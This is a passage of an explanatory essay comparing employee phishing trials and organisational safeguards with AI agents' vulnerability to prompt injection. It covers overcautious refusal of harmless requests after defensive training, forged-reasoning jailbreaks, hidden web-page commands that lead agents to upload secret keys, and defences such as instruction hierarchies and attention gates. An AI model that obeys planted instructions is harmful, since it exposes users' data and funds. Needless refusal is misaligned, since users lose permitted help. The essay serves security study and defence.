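Interviews with 25 of the employees support this. Most of those who had seen the training page closed it without reading it, because they were busy or had already realized the email was a test. The few who read it said they already knew the advice. One employee who could recite the rules for spotting phishing had fallen for all three lures. The interviewees described working through large amounts of email without thinking about phishing, which fits Sawyer and Hancock's finding that people miss more attacks when attacks are rare.

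Other changes made little difference. Training worked as well the next day as immediately after the mistake. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email did not increase reports, and several interviewees thought it silly to reward people for doing their job. A compulsory course did not significantly help employees who had failed twice, although the numbers were small.

If employees fall for phishing more from inattention than from ignorance, much of the problem comes from how human attention works rather than from delegation itself. A clerk reminded about fraud before every email would start to ignore the reminder. A developer can include the same reminder with every message an AI agent reads, although the agent may still draw the wrong conclusion.

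### Staff as a fast detector

In the 15-month trial, the company also put a button in its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Participants reported 11,035 of the fake emails, a little over 9%. Even a low rate can be useful against a mass attack, because many recipients get the same email and the company may need only one of them to report it.

About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably come within five minutes. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months. They also caught real attacks, and in the last five months their reports would have exposed 252 phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

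The reports were only modestly accurate, since 3,531 of the 7,191 about emails outside the exercise concerned harmless messages. A program sorted nearly all of them, which left the IT staff with about one and a half cases a day. False alarms therefore did the company very little harm, unlike the assistant's refusal to pay a genuine invoice.

Reports of phishing emails have to arrive before the damage is done. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) compared the timing of first reports and first clicks at an American financial technology company. Among 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, nine were reported before anyone clicked. Removing each email from every inbox as soon as someone reported it would have prevented all the clicks for about half of these lures and some of the clicks for the rest.

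This kind of defence depends on a message reaching many people who differ from one another. If a forged invoice goes to only one assistant, colleagues can't help because they never see it. A thousand copies of the same AI agent might not do as well as a thousand employees, because an email that fools one copy will probably fool many of the others.

### How long a lesson lasts

Researchers estimate that anti-phishing training remains effective for between one month and about six months. Much of this evidence is about how well people recognise phishing when asked to, which is easier than noticing it during a day's work.

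Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, studied a German state surveying office that gave its staff an in-person tutorial. At intervals, employees looked at screenshots of emails and said which were phishing. Across the 409 participants, performance was significantly better immediately after the tutorial and at four months than it had been before the tutorial, but not at six months. The researchers then tried four kinds of reminder. A short video and a set of interactive examples worked best, and both still had an effect six months later.

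In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues had university students judge screenshots of emails before an online course of nearly two hours, after it, and again five months later. At five months, the students still judged the screenshots significantly better than they had before the course. However, practice may have helped, because they judged similar emails all three times.

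Both studies found a benefit from training, one at four months and the other at five, and Reinheimer and colleagues could no longer detect one at six. Ho and colleagues cite both for the claim that the benefit is gone after four to five months, which neither study found. They also describe an earlier study by Tianjian Zhang, in which the knowledge and improvement from a single session disappeared after one month. The studies used different courses, people and tests, so their figures don't describe a single rate of forgetting.

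None of these figures shows how long training reduces real clicks. The closest test is the annual course in San Diego, where people clicked about as often in the first month after the course as they did a year later. An employee can probably keep the ability to spot a suspicious address for months and still not use it when busy. The alertness that follows a failed test seems to fade sooner. Lain and colleagues suggest that this is why trials with widely spaced emails found no benefit, while their own, with three emails in six weeks, did.

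### Trials that favour training

Several studies have reported much better results. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed just over 1,300 employees of 20 companies in a European group through 2024. Anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) found that click rates kept falling over about a year of fake phishing emails at work.

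A falling click rate doesn't show that training caused the fall. Tóth and colleagues had no untrained group, and their lures fooled anywhere from none to 36% of recipients, so a shift towards easier lures could have produced part of the improvement. The rate also depends on how many people have just joined. During hiring periods, newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

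Tóth and colleagues also credit the training for the fact that about 70% of the employees who failed once never failed again. But most of them would not have failed again even if they had learned nothing. If every employee had a constant 5.1% chance of failing each test, the average in the study, and took ten tests, about 78% of those who failed at all would fail exactly once. In the 15-month ETH trial, 69% of those who clicked did so only once, counting trained and untrained staff together.

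Tóth and colleagues suggest that their training succeeded because it was compulsory, whereas the training page in the first ETH trial was optional. Rozema and Davis tested compulsory training against a control group. Before sending any lures, the financial technology company required most of its staff to watch videos and take a quiz, and about half of them also did interactive exercises. Each of the 12,511 employees in the study then received one fake email. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lure mattered more, as in San Diego. Only 7.0% of employees clicked when the lure was easy to spot, compared with 15.0% when it was hard to spot.

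The control group in that trial had only 462 people, because regulations obliged the company to train nearly everyone. That was too few to rule out a benefit as large as the 1.7 points in San Diego. Training seemed to help against hard lures and backfire on easy ones, but this evidence comes from even smaller groups. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a 2025 poster by the same researchers, gave early results from a sample of about 4,000, according to its abstract. The poster's findings were that training had an impact and that interactive exercises had raised reporting by 37%, but in the full trial the effect on reporting was not significant.

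Most of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured success and whom they compared. In laboratory studies, volunteers who have agreed to learn about phishing may spend 15 minutes on it and then take a test, while employees at work close the training page within seconds. In studies that follow a workforce over time, researchers often mistake the effects of easier lures or luck for learning. The randomised trials at work avoid both problems, and their results for embedded training range from clear harm at one company to a small benefit at others. Better courses may be possible, but the ones companies usually buy leave their staff about as easy to fool as before.

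### Lures written by AI

The emails in these trials came from templates people had written for a whole workforce. The ETH researchers say theirs did not imitate carefully targeted attacks on individuals. With little effort, a criminal with a language model can write a different email for every employee, naming a real project and a real colleague, and keep trying new versions. The San Diego results suggest that this matters a great deal, because replacing a typical lure, which fooled about one person in ten, with the vacation email tripled the number of clicks. No training in any of the trials came close to offsetting that increase.

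AI may also change which lures are worth sending. Mercier's explanation for the absurd emails from Nigerian princes depends on scammers having little time to answer people. If a language model can handle the replies, scammers can use a believable story. These inferences come from trials that did not use AI-written lures, so they indicate the direction of the change but not its size.

### What a click measures

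Clicking on a phishing email doesn't always lead to a loss. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5% of the fake emails, but when a lure asked for login details, only 3.0% of recipients entered them. In the first ETH trial, nearly three-quarters of clicks led to a dangerous action, partly because the company counted an opened attachment as a click only if the employee also enabled the program inside it. Some employees may have entered a false password to see what would happen. A stolen password is also less useful to a thief if staff need a security key to log in as well.

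Someone who doesn't click hasn't necessarily recognised the attack. Staff opened only about 35% of the emails for which the university tracked this, so many people passed the test by not reading their email, which an inbox assistant can't do. Microsoft's security software also followed some of the links in San Diego, and the researchers had to remove those visits from the data.

The click rate depends so heavily on the lure that a company can get almost any figure it wants. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a talk about the San Diego trial, Dameff and Mirian (2025) say, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A security department with a target of 2% can meet it by sending fake password-reset emails. For the same reason, it makes little sense to say that people in general fall for phishing 5% or 13% of the time, or to compare such a figure with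 an AI agent's attack success rate on different messages.

Click rates also don't show what employees miss by being cautious. An employee who never opened a link from the personnel department would have a perfect record in the San Diego experiment but would miss real changes to the vacation policy. To tell whether training makes people more discerning or only more suspicious, researchers would also have to count the genuine emails that staff ignore or reject. The screenshot tests did include genuine emails, but participants had nothing to lose by being suspicious.

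The trials provide the least evidence about business email compromise, the fraud that costs companies the most money. Clicking on a link takes a second and hardly feels like a decision, whereas an assistant who pays a forged invoice has usually read it and may have had hours to check it. The ETH researchers' partner company had planned to include a fake message from the chief executive, the classic form of this fraud, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion inside the company.

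## How organisations protect staff who can be fooled

Training leaves most employees about as easy to fool as before, so companies also try to limit the harm when someone falls for a trick. Suppose an assistant who handles a manager's email types the password into a fake login page. The thief can then log in and read the manager's email, unless the company also requires a small device that sits on the assistant's desk.

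### What deception costs

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025, with an average loss of about $123,000. Victims filed nearly eight times as many complaints about phishing and spoofing, but the average loss was about $1,100. The true difference may be smaller, because a thief who steals a password by phishing can use it later for a fraud that the FBI counts in another category.

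Losses reported to the FBI from business email compromise barely grew between 2023 and 2025, from $2.9 billion to $3.0 billion, while losses from all internet crime rose from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. Companies may have become better at protecting their payments, or criminals may have found private investors more profitable. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out unreported fraud.

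Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, analyses more than 22,000 breaches, most from the year to October 2025. It covers stolen information rather than stolen payments. Attackers got in by phishing in 16% of cases and by pretexting, or keeping up an invented story in a live exchange, often by phone, in another 6%. Deception was therefore the first step in a little over a fifth of the breaches. Unrepaired software flaws were a more common way in, at 31%.

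### Filtering out the lures

Email filters reduce the number of lures that staff see. UC San Diego Health, the medical centre that tested ten lures on its staff, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). If those 15 million blocked emails were 99.9% of all the bad ones, a rate assumed here for illustration, about 15,000 would still reach staff each month.

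The medical centre has about 23,000 employees. Each would receive about 650 bad emails a month without the filter, but only about one every six or seven weeks with it. If the 15,000 bad emails that get past the filter each month were as convincing as those in the trial, where staff clicked on 12.7%, staff would still click on about 1,900 a month.

A filter that caught 99.99% would cut those clicks to about 190, but a stricter filter usually also blocks more genuine email. Nearly all of the 15 million delivered emails are genuine, so wrongly blocking one in a thousand would lose about 15,000 a month, some of them about patients. In this example, one delivered email in a thousand is bad, which is a tenth of the lowest rate in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment on how people miss rare attacks.

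Carefully targeted fraud is harder to filter than mass phishing because a forged invoice can look just like a real one. In Verizon's data on blocked email attacks, 80% were plain phishing and only 3% resembled business email compromise, such as a request to change a supplier's bank account. The share could be higher among emails that got through, which the data doesn't include. Email filters also don't stop phone calls and text messages, and 41% of the social engineering breaches involved a channel other than email.

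### Security keys

Many companies ask for a one-time code from an app as well as a password. This stops a thief who has only the password, but a fake login page can ask for both, and the thief can type them into the real page before the code expires. A security key leaves the employee with no code to give away. It is a small device that plugs into a computer, and a basic one cost $20 in 2018. Keys that follow the FIDO2 standard work like this:

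1. When the assistant registers the key with the company's login site, the device creates a private key and a matching public key for that site alone. The private key stays inside the device, and the site stores the public one.
2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, known as a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the device along with the address of the site it is connected to. A page can copy the company's logo, but it can't change the address that the browser reports.
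4. The assistant touches the device. It finds the private key that belongs to that address and signs a response tied to both the challenge and the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and lets the assistant in only if the challenge and the address are correct.

Suppose the real site is login.company.com and the thief has set up login-company.com. The assistant believes the fake site is real and touches the device to log in. The browser gives the device the thief's address, but the device has no private key for that address, so it produces no signature. The thief could pass on a fresh challenge from the real site, but the address would still be wrong. The assistant also could not read the private key out over the phone, even if they wanted to.

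The two pages may look identical to the assistant, as in the theorem, but the browser can always distinguish them by comparing their addresses exactly, so the company no longer relies on a person's judgement to tell them apart.

Google began requiring staff to log in with physical keys in early 2017. The following year, it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that, as far as it knew, none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. That doesn't show how many had been fooled. In 2022, some employees at the internet company Cloudflare did fall for a text message that said their schedule had changed and linked to a fake login page. The attacker tried to log in with the details they had entered but failed because Cloudflare required a physical key for every application (Cloudflare, 2022). Around the same time, attackers broke into another company, Twilio, with a very similar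 attack.

In *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022), Cloudflare says it has had no successful account takeovers since hardware security keys replaced one-time codes. Cloudflare is reporting on itself and sells security products, but the keys' design explains the result well. Their crucial feature, which the company calls "origin binding" in a quote in TechRadar's *Cloudflare says it was almost fooled by a phishing attack*, ties each login to the site's real address.

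Security keys protect only the login, so they don't stop an assistant who has logged in properly from paying a forged invoice. Attackers can also exploit an employee's legitimate access. In 2025, callers persuaded employees at several organisations to connect a malicious app to their customer records on Salesforce, a business software service (Fortune, 2025). The app could then copy the records without anyone stealing a password.

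Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed in an update to *The Cost of a Call* (2025) that similar activity had affected one of Google's own Salesforce systems that June. The intruders got business names and contact details that were largely public already, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the harm was small.

### Call-backs, second approvals and spending limits

Companies need other safeguards for payments, such as the call-back. Before paying into a new account, the assistant phones the supplier on a number from earlier records, because a thief may have written the one in the email. Luminis Health, a hospital group in Maryland, has a similar rule for text messages. If someone texts claiming to be a colleague with a new phone number, staff call the old number or ask the colleague by email or chat, HealthTech reports.

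If 100 suppliers changed banks in a year and each call took 15 minutes, the calls would take 25 hours. The delay might matter more, because a supplier who doesn't answer on Friday afternoon won't get paid until Monday.

A thief can defeat a call-back by taking over the supplier's phone number. In a SIM swap, the thief deceives a mobile company's staff into moving someone's number to a different phone. This seems to be much rarer than payment fraud. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17 million.

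Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before a payment goes out. If each of two people would approve one forged invoice in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one in a hundred. But if the second person sees only the email that the first one forwarded, a good forgery will look genuine to both. The second person may assume that the first has already checked, in which case the company still pays one forgery in ten. The rule works better when the two make different checks, such as when one looks up the order and the other phones the supplier. Every genuine payment takes up two people's time and is delayed if either is away.

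A spending limit caps the loss if an assistant is fooled, though it doesn't make the assistant harder to fool. The limit needs to cover total payments, because a thief can get around a limit on each payment by sending several smaller invoices. If the total is limited to $10,000 a day, a thief who fools the assistant for a whole working week gets at most $50,000. Larger genuine bills have to wait for someone with a higher limit, who then becomes the more attractive target. Companies can put similar limits on AI agents.

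### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It said he had to carry out a secret transaction. He joined a video conference and, following instructions given there, made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totalled HK$200 million, or about US$26 million.

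The executives on the call were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that Hong Kong police described the fraud as one of the first of its kind in the city. The employee had been suspicious of the message, but the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. According to Dezeen, he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

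The fraudsters controlled both the message and the video call, so the call verified nothing, although it seemed to the employee to confirm the message. Seeing several colleagues used to be good evidence that a meeting was real, but AI has weakened it. Phoning the chief financial officer on a known number would still have worked as a check.

Other safeguards could have limited the loss even if nobody had doubted the faces on the call. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million, so if the employee had contacted headquarters after the first one, the company might have lost only about a fifteenth of what it did. A second approver who had not been on the call might have asked why a secret deal needed payments to five accounts. The fraudsters' demand for secrecy discouraged both checks.

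### Getting the money back

A company that discovers a fraud quickly can sometimes get the stolen money frozen. In 2025, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds took on 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and got 58% of that money frozen. But most victims can't count on this help, because the team handles several kinds of fraud and took on less than a sixth as many cases as there were complaints about business email compromise alone.

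One fraud victim's report can protect other victims. In March 2025, someone buying a property in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a thief posing as the title company handling the sale. An FBI team got the receiving account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon fell for a separate fraud and wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the earlier case and queried the payment, and the sending bank recalled it. Staff who report phishing emails protect their colleagues in much the same way.

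### The help desk

Employees forget passwords and lose security keys, so someone, usually the IT help desk, has to be able to let them back in. Stronger protection for ordinary logins makes a reset more valuable to a thief.

In April 2025, attackers broke into two large British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and then the Co-op. *M&S, Co-op Cyberattackers Duped IT Help Desks into Resetting Passwords* (Claims Journal, 2025) attributed both break-ins to help desks that were tricked into resetting passwords. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital officer, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that an attacker had posed as an employee and answered enough security questions to get the account reset (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Archie Norman, the chairman of M&S, told the same sub-committee that his company's attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation", including an individual's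 details, and that a third party was also involved.

Security questions are poor verification because an impostor can learn the answers and then sound like a forgetful employee. Luminis Health, a hospital group, is concerned about thieves who pose as surgeons and say they need a password reset because a patient is already in the operating room. A help desk that always made callers wait would sometimes delay a real surgeon. Luminis has introduced strict identity checks for resets, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised all companies to review how their help desks work.

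The two retailers fared differently after the break-ins. At the Co-op, the intruders began to misuse the account about an hour after the reset, and automatic alerts reached the security team within minutes. The company had divided its network into separate zones, so its shops, payments and online business kept running. It also blocked the ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). The attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. The company had to rebuild about 40 key pieces of equipment, and for about two weeks it ordered food through back-up procedures.

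M&S discovered the intruders two days after they got in. It shut down many of its systems to contain the intruders, including online sales, which normally bring in a third of its clothing and home revenue. The company estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries. Norman said that a mixture of old and new systems had made it harder to keep parts of the network separate.

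The contrast suggests that how quickly a company detects an attack and how it lays out its network can matter far more than whether an employee was fooled. It doesn't prove that the Co-op's design saved it, because the retailers had different businesses and may have faced different attacks.

### Login prompts and fake rescuers

Some companies send a prompt to an employee's phone whenever someone tries to log in, and the employee taps to approve it. A thief with a stolen password can trigger these prompts repeatedly until the employee approves one by mistake or to make them stop. The safeguard then becomes another request that a tired person has to judge, a problem called approval fatigue.

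A company can make employees less likely to approve a thief's login by requiring them to type in a number from the login screen. An employee who isn't logging in has no number to type, although the thief could phone, claim to be from IT and read it out. A physical security key avoids this problem because a distant thief can't touch the device on the employee's desk.

Attackers also pose as the help desk. In one scheme Verizon describes, they sign an employee up for so many mailing lists that the inbox fills with junk. Someone claiming to be from IT then messages the employee on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, and offers to fix the problem if the employee shares control of the computer. The employee really does have a problem, and the attacker needs no malicious software because the tools for sharing control often come with the computer. A security key doesn't help either, because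 the employee has already logged in on the computer the attacker is using.

IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations found that 13% of attacks involved social engineering, such as impersonating help-desk staff, and that these cost an average of $5.23 million, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Attackers may also have more success by phone than by email. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, the median success rate was 1.4% across 8,395 email campaigns and about 2% across only 35 campaigns that used phone calls, text messages and similar methods.

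### Whether the weakness disappears or moves

With these safeguards, a company may be able to prevent harm even when its employees are fooled. Security keys are the best evidence for this, since Cloudflare's employees were fooled and the attacker still couldn't log in. But the safeguards may only move the weakness to whoever can grant an exception, such as the help desk that resets an account or the manager who can approve a larger payment.

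The attacks of 2025 show that some of the weakness moves, but moving it can still help a great deal. Norman told MPs that 50,000 people work on M&S's systems and that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a thief a usable login, at least one would almost certainly do so. If security keys left only 50 help-desk workers who could be tricked into giving access, each with the same chance of being fooled, the thief's chance of success would fall to about 5%.

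The thief would then concentrate on those 50 people. If he called each of them 20 times and each call had an independent chance of working, his overall chance of success would rise to about 63%. So the company also has to protect the help desk, where it can check requests much more carefully than it could check every email. If each of the 50,000 people needed one reset a year and a thorough identity check took 20 minutes, the checks would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time jobs, which is expensive but small compared with a £300 million loss.

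The pessimistic reading is harder to rebut for payments, because nobody can build a device that detects whether the manager wants to pay for something new. Somebody still has to decide which payments to make, however carefully the company checks and caps them.

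## Whether language models can tell instructions from information

An AI agent that decides which payments to make may have a weakness that a human clerk lacks, because a language model receives the manager's instructions and a letter from outside the company as one stretch of text. A clerk knows which words came from the manager and which came from the letter.

### One sequence of tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the manager asks an AI agent to deal with the morning's email. The software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the manager's request, the emails the agent has fetched, and the model's earlier reasoning and replies into a single sequence. The model reads this sequence and predicts the next token, over and over, until it has written a reply or a command to send a payment.

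The software inserts role tags to show where each part begins and ends. It usually uses separate tags for the system prompt, the user, the model's reasoning, its replies, and the results of tools such as an email program. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) explains that outsiders cannot forge these tags, because the program that splits text into tokens keeps them out of message contents. But the tags mark only the boundaries between parts, so a genuine notice within a fetched web page and one that an attacker typed there are both ordinary text.

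The model also has to keep track of which tags apply to which words. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, and "pay" gets the same numbers whether the manager or a thief wrote it, so the model then has to work out from the context whether the word belongs to an instruction. According to Penman, even Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 can still confuse the user's turns with their own.

### The comparison with database queries

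Programmers have solved a similar problem in databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name. If the program inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type text that completes the command and adds another, such as one that deletes every order. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the command is fixed before the text is added, the database treats the text as a name, whatever it contains.

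In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned that prompt injection may never have a remedy like the one for SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can highlight the data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this adds a distinction that the technology does not inherently make.

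David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records. He argues that they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less harmful, and that a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without the model.

The point about predicting the next token is weaker than it sounds, because a model can work out who wrote a sentence if that helps its predictions, just as it can work out which language the sentence is in. The important question is how reliably it identifies the writer.

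*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* tries to show mathematically that it cannot be perfectly reliable. Suppose someone sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guesser will be wrong at a rate of

½(1 − TV)

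where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model. It is 1 if they never produce the same numbers and 0 if they produce the same numbers equally often. At 0.98, the best guesser would be wrong 1% of the time.

The proof establishes some overlap at the first step, where the model converts a common word into the same numbers whoever wrote it. It assumes overlap at the later steps, where the model decides what to do. That later overlap could be very small in a well-designed model, and the result does not cover designs that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by construction. The preprint compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as if it were program code. Engineers needed about three decades and several layers of protection to bring buffer overflows under control.

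### Judging the speaker by style

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models go by the tags or by how the text sounds. They first attacked six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. For each of 313 harmful requests, another language model wrote a passage in the style of the target's reasoning, concluding that the request was acceptable. The researchers added this passage to the user's message. A model that recognised it as the user's writing would have no reason to trust it.

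The models complied with no more than 4% of the requests when the researchers sent them plainly or when attackers used standard tricks. With the forged reasoning, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to more than 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. But when another model reworded the forgeries to remove the target's characteristic phrasing while keeping the argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

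Forged reasoning also worked on agents. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secret keys. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against every other model. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time.

Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal numbers which role the model has assigned to each token. For training, they wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in every role tag in turn, so the probes could learn only the tags' effect. They then put real users' messages from 200 conversations inside the tag for tool results, which is where an agent finds a stranger's email. In four open models, the probes still rated the messages 76% to 88% likely to be the user's, though they should have found almost no user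 text if the models had relied on the tag.

These ratings also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a file, the attacks whose commands the probe rated least like user text succeeded 2% of the time, and those it rated most like user text succeeded 70% of the time. Simply stating that the text came from the user was often enough, so the attacker did not need a skilful imitation.

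Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar injections mainly because they have memorised what attacks look like. More training of this kind helps against the attacks it covers, but a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also treat the manager's request that way. The researchers think a lasting solution requires a model to represent the true source of text internally, but leave open how design and training could achieve this.

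The probes covered only four models, none larger than 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), so the newest models may differ. Forged reasoning has also become much less effective against OpenAI's newer models, as described earlier. Those models may recognise where text came from, or they may only have learned to spot forged reasoning; the success rates are consistent with either explanation.

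### Training models to rank their instructions

Developers also train models to give some sources more authority than others. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed such a ranking, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. OpenAI now ranks the system prompt first, then the developer, the user and tool results. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that applying the hierarchy is a different skill from following instructions, because the model has to know which instruction prevails when two conflict.

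*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking precisely. The model starts with every response it could give. It removes those that the highest-ranked source rules out, then does the same for each lower source in turn. If a source's instructions would leave no response, the model ignores them. For example, if the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model refuses the user's request.

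OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions. An attacking model wrote a message that contradicted a higher-ranking instruction, then tested and revised it several times. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. After training, the model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on a fixed set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%.

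People who could revise their attacks did better than one would expect from the fixed tests. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 such people and offered bounties, usually $510 per combination of model and task type, split among those who succeeded. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version (about 52, versus 33). When a second copy of the model checked each answer, they succeeded on 7.1%.

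A model can do well in this kind of training by refusing anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that was not confidential. When they left these out, the model's score for handling harmless requests correctly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. The full training hardly affected results in science and mathematics, but judges preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

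The trained model still had weaknesses that a persistent attacker could find. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. *SecPO* (2026) describes a different kind of training against attacks. Compared with a standard method, this training lowered the success rate of one attack on a small Llama model from 8.7% to 5.8% but raised that of another from 9.7% to 10.6%. Both attacks assumed an attacker who could see inside the model.

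*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which prompt injection can defeat a model's ranking of instructions. The model may treat outside text as an instruction when it is only information, or it may let an outside instruction override a higher-ranked one. A model that has learned the ranking perfectly can still make the first mistake, for example by taking a thief's message for the manager's and giving it the manager's authority.

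### Marking origin inside the model

The software that assembles the text can identify which parts came from the manager and which from an email. Several research teams have built models that receive this information through a channel outsiders cannot write to.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) change the numbers that represent a token when it belongs to data, turning each pair (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*). The word "pay" in an email therefore starts with different numbers from the same word in the manager's request. The researchers tested whether six small open models would carry out an unrelated order among their instructions but ignore the same order in the data. ASIDE raised the scores by 12 to 44 percentage points, although the models had not been trained on any attacks. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for one set of injections, but only from 45% to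 36% for another.

A simpler approach is to add a learned label to the numbers that represent each token, but this seems less effective. Zverev and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve how well models separate instructions from information. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the labels mostly shifted a model's threshold for refusing and did less to improve how accurately it resolved conflicts.

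Penman attaches small trained networks to nearly every layer of a model, where they alter its internal numbers only for tokens that the software marks as untrusted. This raised the open model Qwen3.5-9B's score on the same test of separation from 24.3% to 98.8%. In another test, the model could quote all 500 marked passages exactly, so it was still reading them. An attacker with access to all the model's internal numbers succeeded on 72% of 50 test items. Further training against such attacks reduced that rate to 14%.

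The most thoroughly tested design so far controls attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes the next one. A model has many attention heads, which do different jobs. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each head gates that can reduce the attention it pays to untrusted tokens. A head that helps the model follow instructions can learn to ignore untrusted text, such as emails, while another still draws facts from it. The gates added only 46,080 parameters to a Llama model with 70 billion.

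Shilov and colleagues trained language models to write injections, rewarding them for each success. The best of these attackers succeeded 97% of the time against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 85% after defensive training of the kind used in *Meta-SecAlign*, and 10% with the gates. The 10% figure may be too low, because an attacker trained directly on the gated model succeeded too rarely to learn much. Attackers with full access to the gated model could still break it half the time, but needed about three times as much computing power as without the gates.

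The researchers also repeated Ye and colleagues' measurements. With the gates, the probes identified tool results much more reliably and rated planted commands as less like user text. So the model represented who was speaking more accurately, which Ye and colleagues thought a lasting solution would require.

The gates also made the models worse at some tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that puts agents in changing environments, the gated Llama model completed 18.3% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 33.7% for the ordinary model. When GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and flag any planted instructions, it flagged 11% without the gates but only 3% with them. It is useful for an assistant to ignore planted instructions, but the user would also like to be told about them.

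*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) reports attack success rates near zero for a model that labels every token with one of four origins and strongly discourages attention to untrusted tokens. However, in the training examples only the planted sentence was labeled untrusted, while the document around it counted as trusted. Software handling a real email cannot label it this way unless it has already found the planted sentence. It could label the whole email untrusted, but the agent might then give the email too little attention to do its job.

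All these designs also need someone to decide which sources may give orders. Shilov and colleagues point out that some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions, as when it installs a program by following the steps on a web page. The manager who forwards a colleague's to-do list also wants the agent to carry it out. If the software marks the list as data, the agent may summarise it instead of doing the tasks.

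### False statements without instructions

Even if engineers separated instructions from information perfectly, so that no email could give the agent an order, a thief could still send false bank details for a supplier, as an earlier section described. Parameterised queries have the same limit. They stop the database from running a command typed into the account number field, but they don't stop it from storing the thief's account number instead of the supplier's.

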